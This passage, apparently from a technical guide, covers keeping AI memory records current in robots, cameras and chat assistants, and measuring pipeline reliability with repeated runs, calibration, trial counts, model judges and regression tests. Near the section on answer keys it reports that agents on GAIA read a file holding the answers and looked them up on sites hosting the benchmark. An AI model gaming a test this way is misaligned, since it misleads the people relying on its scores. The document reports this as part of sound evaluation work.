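The researchers tested both robots in a kitchen, a game room and a meeting room, rearranging each room three times. DynaMem completed 70% of 30 requests and OK-Robot 30%. In 53.3% of its attempts, OK-Robot failed to find an object that had moved, compared with 6.7% for DynaMem. Part of DynaMem's advantage comes from exploring and from being able to report that an object is missing, rather than from updating the map. In two New York apartments, DynaMem completed 9 of 17 requests. Four of the eight failures happened during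 navigation and four while picking up or placing the object.

Liu, Guo and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed, using recorded data from nine environments. The full method answered 70.6% of location queries correctly, compared with 67.8% without deletion and 59.2% without the detector check. The detector examines a stored image, so it can reject a blue bowl when the query was for a red one. But it can't detect that someone has removed the bowl since the image was stored.

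*DREAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a new observation near the target. The robot stops every 1 to 1.5 m to update its map. Once it comes within 2 m of the object's remembered position, it concentrates on checking that spot. If it detects the object more than 0.5 m from its mapped position, it discards the old position and plans a new route. A VLM also confirms that the object is the right one.

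In four laboratory rooms, someone moved the target after the robot first located it. DREAM completed 50 of 80 tasks and DynaMem completed 39 of 80. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (51.5% to 72.3% for DREAM and 38.1% to 59.5% for DynaMem). DREAM also did slightly better at every stage, including picking objects up, so better memory may not explain the whole difference.

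DREAM also handles records that become wrong even though no object has moved. A robot continually corrects its estimate of its own position, and each correction can leave older observations in the wrong place on the map. When a correction exceeds 10 cm or 5 degrees, DREAM can rebuild the affected part of the map from stored images.

A map falls behind while the system is updating it. When Yan and colleagues replayed the same recordings through three systems, DREAM needed about half a second per frame and at most 0.63 GB of memory. DynaMem needed up to 2.4 seconds and 10.4 GB, because its map kept growing. DovSG stored its records compactly but took about two minutes per frame, too slow for a room where people are moving things.

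### Records of things that never happened

A record can also be false from the start if the pipeline stores what was supposed to happen. *VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that carries parts to an assembly point and sometimes drops one on the way. A VLM that receives only the current picture can't tell whether the robot has placed the part, dropped it or never picked it up, because the gripper is empty in all three cases. In the paper's tests, such VLMs consistently mistook a dropped part for a placed one and went on to the next step.

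VLM-DEWM records an action's effects either completely or not at all. Before the robot acts, the VLM must output a description of the scene, a proposed action and the expected result in a fixed format. Code checks the description against the stored records. After the action, code updates the records only if the arm's sensors indicate success and a new observation confirms the expected change. If the gripper should be holding a gear but is empty, code restores the earlier records and the robot searches for the gear.

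The researchers tested this in a simulated assembly task with 50 trials, using Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of these systems:

| System | Assemblies completed | Model calls per trial |
|---|---|---|
| VLM-DEWM | 94% | 75 |
| SAGE, which keeps a text log | 72% | 261 |
| Gemini alone | 28% | 1 |
| GEAR, which never updates its records | 0% | 148 |

GEAR did worse than Gemini running without stored memory, because GEAR's plans relied on stored positions that the robot's own actions had made out of date. In a second simulation, where a robot explored a town, VLM-DEWM kept the correct state of 93% of the objects out of view, compared with 56% for SAGE. The simulations supplied perfect object outlines and positions, so these scores measure record-keeping without the perception errors a real camera would add.

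On a real robot arm, VLM-DEWM succeeded in 95% of 60 trials, but the researchers induced failures in only 20. VLM-DEWM identified the cause of the failure on the first attempt in 6 of those 20 trials and after several rounds in another 11. The competing systems completed no trials. If their trials included some without an induced failure, the difference in success rates must reflect more than the ability to recover from induced failures.

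False records also arise when a VLM writes the memory itself. In a simulated robot system by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAMMA*, one VLM watches short stretches of video and adds lines of text to a store. A second VLM reads only the text and chooses the robot's next step. Because the system logs each line together with the frames behind it, the researchers could check whether a failure came from a missing fact, the wrong object, the wrong time or the robot arm. They found three recurring errors in the VLM's reports:

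- It reported an action as complete when the action usually finishes, rather than when the frames showed it. In one case, it recorded that the robot had pressed a button that was still sticking out.
- It gave plausible coordinates that appeared nowhere in its input.
- It identified the direction of circular movements no better than chance, even after fine-tuning on 1,600 examples.

The remedy is a program that checks each claim against the detector's output before the claim takes effect. The program can accept the claim, correct it, reject it, or hold it until evidence appears. The robot completed 66.0% of tasks with these checks and 51.2% without them. It completed 84.1% when its instructions came from a program with access to the simulator's hidden state. Holding unproven claims of button presses raised success on one counting task from 57% to 84%. About three fifths of the overall gain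 came from two of the sixteen tasks, in which code, rather than the VLM, calculated the direction of movement and wrote the record.

The checks matter more for weaker models. When a 0.8-billion-parameter VLM replaced the 9-billion-parameter one, the checks raised success from 32.3% to 57.4%. The checks can also hold back a true claim. The robot then keeps trying the previous step, and it fails the task if the evidence doesn't appear before time runs out. Each step takes one detector run and two VLM calls. The simulation paused while these ran, so the scores don't reflect the delay. Liu, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both VLMs, and the checks may matter even more for models used without fine-tuning.

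### Movement or measurement error?

Even with accurate detections, a pipeline has to decide whether a change in an object's measured position is a real move or a measurement error. Chaudhari and colleagues faced this problem with LEDGER, their system for turning first-person video into object records. Half of the real moves in their test videos were shorter than 0.8 m, while one position estimate in twenty was off by more than 0.84 m, so no distance threshold could separate moves from errors. With a threshold of 0.3 m, LEDGER counted about twice as many moves as it should have. With 0.8 m, its count was within one of the true number 57.3% of the time.

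LEDGER did better with the lower threshold when three observations in a row also had to show the object away from its old place. The share of counts within one of the true number rose to 67.4%. However, this rule makes LEDGER miss brief moves. At one frame every four seconds, three observations take at least eight seconds, so it would not record that someone had moved the keys elsewhere for five seconds. Requiring several frames to show the same result before an alert involves the same trade-off.

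The researchers also traced where information got lost on its way to the answer:

| Stage | What goes wrong | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | An object missing from the video's word list never gets a record | About 1 in 10 objects that questions asked about |
| Linking sightings | One object becomes several records, or gets none | Number of records exactly right for 11% of counting questions |
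| Storing details | The record lacks the object's true movements or the furniture it rested on | Supplying the movements added 12 points of accuracy, and naming the furniture another 25 |
| Retrieval | The search returns a similar object | 10% of positions wrong by more than 3 m |
| Answering | The model doesn't use the evidence it receives | A fixed rule did 3 points better than GPT-5.4 |

These figures suggest that richer records would help more than a better answering model, though they come from different sets of questions and can't be added up. On 2,400 questions about kitchen videos, the records raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 29.7% to 42.6%. A system that looked at the video when answering reached 63.3%, and people reached 93.3% on a sample.

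LEDGER's accuracy also dropped when a recording moved to a different place, falling to about the level of guessing from the question alone. This was partly because the search returned objects from the earlier place. Building a separate memory for each place recovered about half of the loss. LEDGER builds its memory only after a recording has ended, so a live system may do worse.

### Facts that change without anyone mentioning it

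Chat assistants keep records too, such as where a user lives or how they get to work. Users rarely say when an old fact no longer applies. Someone who once mentioned cycling to work every day may later mention a broken leg without mentioning cycling. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such conflicts and hid them in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, such as a home in Seattle and a new lease in Portland. In others, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines another.

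Each conflict comes with three queries, making 1,200 in all. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user rides every day. The third mentions neither fact but depends on the change, such as a request for this week's commuting plan. The next table averages the results for both kinds of conflict:

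| System | Recognized that the fact was outdated | Rejected a false assumption | Acted on the change unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

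Models could recognize that a fact was outdated and still fail to act on the change. Qwen3.5-27B recognized 59% of the outdated facts when asked, but accounted for the change in only 31% of ordinary requests. Nearly every system accepted false assumptions, so a user who has forgotten that a fact changed will rarely get a correction.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one conflict, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there. A holiday would explain the scorpion equally well. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests, so the individual scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

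Storing a new fact isn't enough if the old one still ranks above it in searches. For the direct questions, LightMem, a ready-made memory program, retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but it ranked the old evidence first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence first in only 5.2%. The problem began when LightMem stored the new fact. It found the old record among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but judged that only 3.3% of those old records needed an update, so both versions stayed in the store.

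### Old facts that the search still returns

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer with an outdated fact when they are also given the current one. For each of 74 questions, the models received four numbered statements, including the current one, and were told that a higher number replaces a lower one. When the other three statements were unrelated to the question, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version cut their accuracy to 44.6% and 87.8%, respectively. All 50 wrong answers across the two models gave the outdated fact.

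Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the retrieved text always included the current statement. Retrieving more records in response to wrong answers may therefore lower accuracy further.

The statements were invented, and the outdated ones often matched real-world knowledge. One outdated statement correctly credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Beaumarchais, and the newer one credited it to Thomas Kyd. The models may have chosen the outdated version partly because of a language prior. This would matter less for the location of someone's keys, because a model has no prior knowledge of it.

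In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) varied how current and credible an outdated note looked. In one scenario, the current calendar entry lists a meeting in Room B, while a stored note lists it in Room A. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. When the note was plainly marked as older, the three larger models almost never followed it. When the note was made to look as current and credible as possible, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest 100% of the time. The largest model would have been right every time without any stored memory.

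The date had the strongest effect on the larger models. Giving the outdated note a newer date than the calendar entry raised the share of wrong choices by 52 to 56 percentage points for the two larger models and by 15 to 26 for the two smaller ones, averaged over the other changes. A date one day newer was enough. The larger models read the dates correctly and relied on them, so a false date misled them more. Removing the label that marked the text as a note raised wrong choices by 23 to 39 points, while giving it an official-sounding source raised them by only 11 to 14.

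### Resolving conflicts when writing or when reading

When new information conflicts with a stored record, a pipeline can resolve the conflict immediately or keep both versions and let the model choose between them when someone asks. Hu and Ramachandran compared the two approaches on four models. When both versions were kept, adding details such as dates to the records helped all four models but solved the problem only for the larger ones. Resolving the conflict beforehand brought all four close to perfect accuracy.

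When two records clearly describe the same thing, code can resolve the conflict without a model. The kitchen pipeline does this by keeping only the newest sighting of each object. A model is needed when the conflict has to be inferred, such as when a record of a broken leg means that a record of a cycling commute may be out of date.

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks for outdated records when it stores new information. It first looks for existing records that the new information might affect, including those on related topics, so a move to another city also prompts a check of commuting habits. A language model then labels each record as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. CUPMEM treats only valid records as current facts when it answers questions. If a question assumes an outdated fact, the system rejects the assumption and answers from the valid records. With the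 same GPT-4o-mini model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

The gain was much smaller for ordinary requests, where CUPMEM accounted for the change only 37.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 63.0% of the time by reading the whole history without a separate memory. The two approaches might work better together, but the tests didn't combine them.

Resolving conflicts early requires model calls for every new piece of information, including facts that nobody will ever ask about. A wrong decision also affects every later answer. The scores in *STALE* don't reflect this risk, because all three queries concern facts that have changed. A system that retired valid records too readily would not score lower. A builder should therefore add questions about facts that have not changed, such as whether a user who has broken a leg still lives at the same address.

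Marking a record as outdated is safer than erasing it. CUPMEM keeps outdated records as history, and VLM-DEWM can restore an archived record if the robot sees the object again.

### Timestamps and expiry

The results on false dates show that code should set each timestamp to the time of the observation. If the kitchen pipeline copied its records to a new file every night and stamped them with the time of copying, a week-old sighting of the keys would look fresh, and a stronger model might trust it more.

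Code can also refuse to use records beyond a certain age. This is a hard constraint, but it discards true records along with false ones. Suppose that the keys move four times a day, as before, and that questions are equally likely to arrive at any time in the 12 hours after the last sighting:

| Age limit | Correct answers | Wrong answers | True records withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 57% | 0% |
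| 6 hours | 32% | 18% | 12% |
| 3 hours | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| 1 hour | 8% | 1% | 36% |

All figures are shares of the questions asked. With a three-hour limit, the system almost never gives a wrong answer, but it withholds more correct answers than it gives. A record that has just reached the limit is still right 61% of the time.

When a person asks the question, giving the record with its time is better than withholding it. "The keys were beside the kettle at 08:10" remains true wherever the keys are now, and the person may remember what happened next. Age limits make more sense when a machine acts on the record, since a robot arm has no such memories to draw on.

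### Looking again before acting

The most direct remedy is to check the record against the world just before using it. In the kitchen, this takes one more frame and one more VLM call. Suppose the record is three hours old, so it has a 61% chance of being right. Suppose the VLM recognizes the keys in 80% of frames that contain them and reports them in 2% of frames that don't.

- If the VLM reports the keys beside the kettle, the record is right 98% of the time.
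- If it doesn't, the record is still right 24% of the time.

A positive result is therefore good enough to act on, but a single negative result is weak grounds for deleting the record. VLM-DEWM lowers a record's confidence score each time the robot scans the area without finding the object. It marks the record as uncertain and then archives it only after the score has fallen far enough.

The number of failed looks to require depends on how often the pipeline looks. For a camera that takes a frame every ten seconds and a VLM that misses the keys in 20% of frames, independently each time:

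| Misses in a row before deletion | Average time until a true record is deleted | Longest delay in deleting a false record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 26 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 11 hours | 50 seconds |
| 10 | 4 years | 100 seconds |

The last column assumes that the VLM doesn't report keys that aren't there. Waiting for ten misses has little downside and would almost eliminate wrong deletions if the misses were independent. But a newspaper on top of the keys hides them in every frame, so the pipeline would delete a true record after 100 seconds. To prevent this, the prompt can include a separate question about whether the place is in plain view, and code can count a miss only when the answer is "yes". DynaMem's rule works on the same principle, since it deletes a cube only when the camera has measured something behind it.

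The pipeline cannot recheck a place that has no camera. If the keys are now in a hall with no camera, a new frame of the kitchen can show that they are no longer beside the kettle, but not where they went. The pipeline can then report the last sighting and add that the keys are no longer there.

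## Measuring the reliability of the whole pipeline

Average accuracy doesn't show how a system's errors are distributed. Suppose two kitchen cameras each recognize a pan on a lit burner in 80% of tests. Camera A recognizes every steel pan but no glass ones, and a fifth of the tests use glass pans. Camera B misses any pan one time in five, at random. The household could avoid camera A's misses by not using glass pans, while a second look would catch most of camera B's. Running each test five times distinguishes the two cameras, because camera A passes all five runs on 80% of the tests and camera B on only about 33% (0.8⁵).

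### Repeated runs

Researchers usually report two figures for repeated runs: the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs, written pass@k, and the share that it solves every time, written pass^k. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives both for eight runs on auditing tasks. The last column shows what pass^8 would be if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent:

| Model | Average success | Solved in all eight runs | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
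|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% | under 0.1% |

The models did far better than the figures in the last column, so their failures were concentrated on particular tasks, as with camera A. But the failures were also partly random. Opus 5.5 solved 87% of the tasks at least once, but this includes 43% that it solved in some runs and failed in others. GLM-5.2 had a much lower average than GPT-6 Astra, but the share of tasks it solved in every run was slightly higher.

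The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time can be larger over more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. A pipeline that used an excellent verifier to choose among the 20 runs could approach 89% success, while one that acted on the first answer would get about 52%.

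Counting only the best attempt can hide most of the difference between models. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times on tasks that involve calling other software. The models' best-of-five scores were within 7 points of each other, but their scores for passing all five runs were spread over 44 points.

### Four dimensions and their formulas

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a fuller set of measures, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They apply it to agents, which are models that choose their own steps and tools, but most of it also suits fixed pipelines. It has four dimensions:

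- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is whether the system still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words a request differently.
- Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety is how often the system breaks its rules, and how much harm results.

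**Outcome consistency.** If a task succeeds in a share p of its runs, its score is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. A task that succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.8², or 0.64. If the runs are independent, it passes eight in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A task that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score means little without the accuracy.

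A small number of runs makes a system look more consistent than it is. With five runs, a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.20 on average instead of 0. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint's formula understated consistency by giving zero to every task with mixed results, so the preprint's scores are not comparable with the corrected ones.

**Prompt robustness** is accuracy with reworded instructions divided by accuracy with the original instructions, capped at 1. A system that scores 80% with the original wording and 72% with rewordings has a prompt robustness of 0.90.

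**Calibration.** Code groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The score is

1 − Σ (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about pans:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 |

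Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.91.

**Brier score.** For each answer, let c be the confidence and y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The version that Rabanser and colleagues use, in which higher is better, is

1 − average of (c − y)²

In the example, this is 0.78. The Brier score also reflects whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which calibration does not measure. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a confidence threshold could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separation on its own and call it discrimination. They pair right answers with wrong ones and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence.

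Their overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. They report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

### Results for 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the model handles requests from simulated airline customers. Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. Further runs used five rewordings of each task, deliberate tool faults and altered data formats. After each task, the model rated its own confidence.

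Across the two benchmarks, average accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate system came third for reliability. The same model could also differ greatly between benchmarks, as Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* shows:

| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
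| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Even the safety score, which is not included in the average, can look high despite important failures. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model broke at least one rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The safety score is 1 minus the product of these two numbers, or 0.96. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

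Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rewording the instructions usually hurt performance more than injected faults did. Average prompt robustness was between 0.76 and 0.96.

However, the fault test may have been too easy. It injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode, the program that injects the faults also retries each failed call up to three times. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would have received an error in only about 2% of calls.

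*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested three models with up to 60% of calls failing or arriving late. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share solved every time fell sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three, the gap between the two shares grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This conclusion depends partly on how they built the overall score. According to a review of the preprint on PREreview, an open peer review site, equal weights don't suit every use, since a bank would care more about harm than about varying costs. Its other criticisms are that the measures may overlap, that self-reported confidence depends on the wording of the question, and that nobody had established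 how reliable the model judging harm was.

The scales are also hard to compare. Most robustness scores were already above 0.9, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. A system with 16.7% accuracy still scored 0.69 for reliability, partly because failing every time counts as consistent. A rise of 0.1 in the reliability score may therefore be a larger improvement than it appears.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its true average accuracy scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time. This makes it harder to separate reliability from capability, although it should have raised the scores of the more accurate models rather than caused the lag.

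Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate system would be perfectly consistent, but note that current systems are far from perfect. At equal accuracy, a system that fails on known tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails unpredictably. This argument holds whether or not reliability generally lags behind capability.

Later results are mixed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents, running on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on reproducing the results of scientific papers. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents succeeded in 93% of runs with an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

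*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests models on diagnosing the causes of faults, with three runs per case. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, improved reliability more than capability. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

The ranking of current models by consistency also depends on the task. On software engineering problems in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus solved more tasks at least once (47 against 36). On the auditing tasks, Opus was much more consistent than Astra. A builder therefore can't assume that a model's consistency in one published test will hold for a kitchen camera.

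### How many trials a claim needs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability must define failure, describe the operating conditions, and include evidence. "The camera is 99% reliable" does none of these. A testable claim would be "In this kitchen, in daylight or with the ceiling light on, the system misses fewer than 1% of pans left on a lit burner for ten minutes."

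A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n:

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a pipeline's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials if none fail, 473 if one fails, and 628 if two fail. Small tests therefore support only weak claims. In the study by Nadgir and colleagues, one agent solved all 39 tasks, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extended down to 91%.

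Comparing two versions takes even more trials. A builder who tests each version on a separate sample needs about 900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%.

### Why frames from one video are not independent

A pan left on a burner for ten minutes appears in 60 of the kitchen camera's frames. They all show the same pan, flame and lighting, so the VLM's errors tend to repeat. If there are n frames in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, they are worth about

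n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent frames. Five incidents provide 300 frames, but with a correlation of 0.5 these are worth only about ten independent ones. A test without errors would then put the upper bound near 26% instead of 1%.

Wan and colleagues had the same problem with their longest tasks, which they ran five times in each of 11 simulated environments. GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of these 55 runs. If the runs were independent, the 90% confidence interval would be about 63% to 83%. The researchers instead drew 11 environments at random, with repeats allowed, kept each environment's five runs together and recalculated the pass rate. Doing this 2,000 times gave an interval of 45.5% to 90.9%.

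When measuring missed pans, each incident counts as one trial, however many frames it fills. With ten real incidents a month, 300 trials would take two and a half years, so the builder has to stage most of them. Repeating the same frame 300 times would measure consistency on that frame and reveal almost nothing about other pans. The trials also have to cover many kitchens to support a claim about kitchens in general.

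### Who decides whether an answer is right

When the correct answer comes from a short list, as with the kitchen's "yes", "no" and "unclear", code can compare the model's answer with an answer key. This is fast and repeatable, but both the code and the key can be wrong. An independent reviewer found six faults in Wan and colleagues' checking code. Two made it reject correct work, for example by accepting only one of two valid success codes. The other four let an agent pass without doing the required work, for example by guessing a web address.

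Before the review, Wan and colleagues had tested every checker in three ways. The checker had to fail a run in which the agent did nothing, pass a known correct solution, and fail the same solution with its evidence corrupted. A builder can run the same tests on the kitchen's scoring code in an afternoon, although these tests did not catch the six faults.

Answer keys can contain many errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 task errors in a 45-task benchmark and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut. Agents can also find the answers. On GAIA, Princeton University researchers discovered that a file the agents could access contained the correct answers, and that some agents looked them up on websites that host the benchmark. The researchers have since blocked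 access to both sources.

The people who write the answer key also make mistakes, as the corrections to POPE showed. Two people should label at least a sample of frames without seeing each other's labels or the model's answer. If they disagree on 5% of frames, the test can't reliably distinguish a system that is 97% accurate from one that is 99% accurate. Frames they can't agree on should go in a separate group, where "unclear" may be the correct answer.

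For free text, such as the camera's replies about keys, builders often use another model as the judge. They need to measure the judge's errors against human labels. For example, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of Hsu and colleagues' human annotators about 91% of the time, which leaves too much error to measure a failure rate of 1%.

A judge's errors also distort the score in a predictable way. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. For a system that is 90% accurate, it would accept 87.5% of all answers (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2). A builder who has measured both of the judge's rates can reverse the calculation:

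true accuracy = (share accepted − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

This works poorly when failures are rare, because most rejections are then false alarms. If the system errs on 1% of questions, 86% of the answers this judge rejects are correct. A person should therefore check every rejected answer and a random sample of the accepted ones.

Li, Ko and colleagues used model judges to check whether their simulated customers had kept to the facts they were given. The judges labeled 19,390 of the customers' messages, and two people reviewed 120 of those messages. The reviewers largely confirmed the judges' approvals but confirmed their objections much less often.

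### When the model changes

A measured error rate applies only to the combination of model version, prompt, settings and surrounding software that was tested. Changing the surrounding software alone can make a large difference. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort solved 94.9% of the tasks with one agent program and 51.3% with another.

A newer model can also do worse with the same prompts. On the office tasks of Li, Ko and colleagues, average success was 65.4% for GPT-5.4, 61.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra. On car insurance tasks, it fell from 62.7% for GPT-5.4 to 46.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models improved, from 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.5% for Opus 5.

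Builders choose when to make some of these changes, but a provider may also alter a hosted model without changing its name. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 short tests every day on models from seven companies, at a daily cost of less than $50. In a trial in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance appeared to drop within days, and OpenAI then announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the change caused the drop.

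In the second half of August, daily scores varied enough that the top three models often swapped places. With about 100 tests and three models so close, this could happen even if the models hadn't changed. Even with the randomness setting at zero, answers can vary because of rounding and the load on the provider's servers. A builder needs to know the normal daily variation before treating a bad day as evidence that a model has changed.

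A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The builder keeps a fixed set of labeled cases, runs the old and new versions on all of them, and compares the results case by case. Suppose there are 200 frames, each from a different scene:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 170 | 7 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 8 |

Accuracy rises from 88.5% to 92.5%. McNemar's test uses only the 22 frames on which the versions differ, of which the new version gets 15 right and 7 wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time, so the improvement could be due to chance. The seven frames that the new version gets wrong should also be checked, because if they all show a pan on a lit burner, the new version is worse at the camera's main job.

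*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adapts this test to repeated runs by counting the tasks that enter or leave the group solved every time. It also uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successful runs on each task and so takes smaller changes into account, such as a frame that the old version got right in all five runs and the new version in three.

Frequent testing produces its own false alarms. A daily test that wrongly signals a change 5% of the time would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring signals on two days in a row would cut this to about one a year if the false alarms were independent.

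### A test plan for the kitchen camera

For every frame, the system should store the picture and its capture time, the exact model version, the prompt and settings, the VLM's raw answer, the verifier's decision, any change to the stored records, and the state of the warning count. For every alert and reply, it should store the time and the record it used. It should also log the hours when monitoring was working, so that the builder can calculate how often false warnings occur.

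*Which rates to report.* *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping measures separate and setting minimum results before the test runs. For the kitchen, these might be:

| Measure | One trial | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pans | One staged incident, with a warning due within seven minutes | 5% |
| False warnings | One week of normal use | One a week |
| Hallucinated pans | One scene with a bare hob | 2% |
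| Outdated key locations given as current | One unseen move, then a question | 5% |
| "Unclear" answers in good light | One scene | 10% |
| Time without monitoring | One month | 1% |

To show with 95% confidence that the system misses at most 5% of pans, the builder needs 59 staged incidents with no misses, or 93 with one miss. Three weeks without a false warning would support the limit of one false warning a week. The staged incidents should vary the pan, burner, lighting and clutter, and an adult should stand just out of view throughout. Running 50 of the scenes five times each would show how many results depend on chance. The builder should also report the typical and the longest warning delay.

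*Which faults to inject.* Each fault needs an expected response, written down in advance:

| Fault | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The VLM service is down for an hour | The household gets a message that monitoring has stopped |
| The VLM's reply is cut off | Code rejects it, retries once and logs the failure |
| Something covers the lens | The system reports a blocked view, not an empty hob |
| The camera keeps sending the same old frame | Code notices the unchanged capture time and treats it as an outage |
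| An old frame arrives after a newer one | The newer record of the keys stays |
| A newspaper covers the keys | The record stays, with its original time |
| Someone carries the keys into the hall | The reply gives the last sighting and its time |
| A user asks "have you seen my keys?" | The reply gives the same location as for "where are my keys?" |

The builder should repeat the first four faults while a pan is on a lit burner, when they could do the most harm.

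*When to test again.* The builder should run the whole test plan before switching to a new model version, and run the regression set after any change to the prompt, settings, schema, warning rule or camera position. Running 200 fixed frames every night would add about 2% to the daily calls and could reveal an unannounced change to the model. Labeling fresh frames each month would show whether the old results still hold. The builder should add every real failure to the regression set, but keep some labeled scenes out of all prompt tuning, because a prompt adjusted until it passes a fixed set may do well only on that set.

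## When fine-tuning does better than pipeline design

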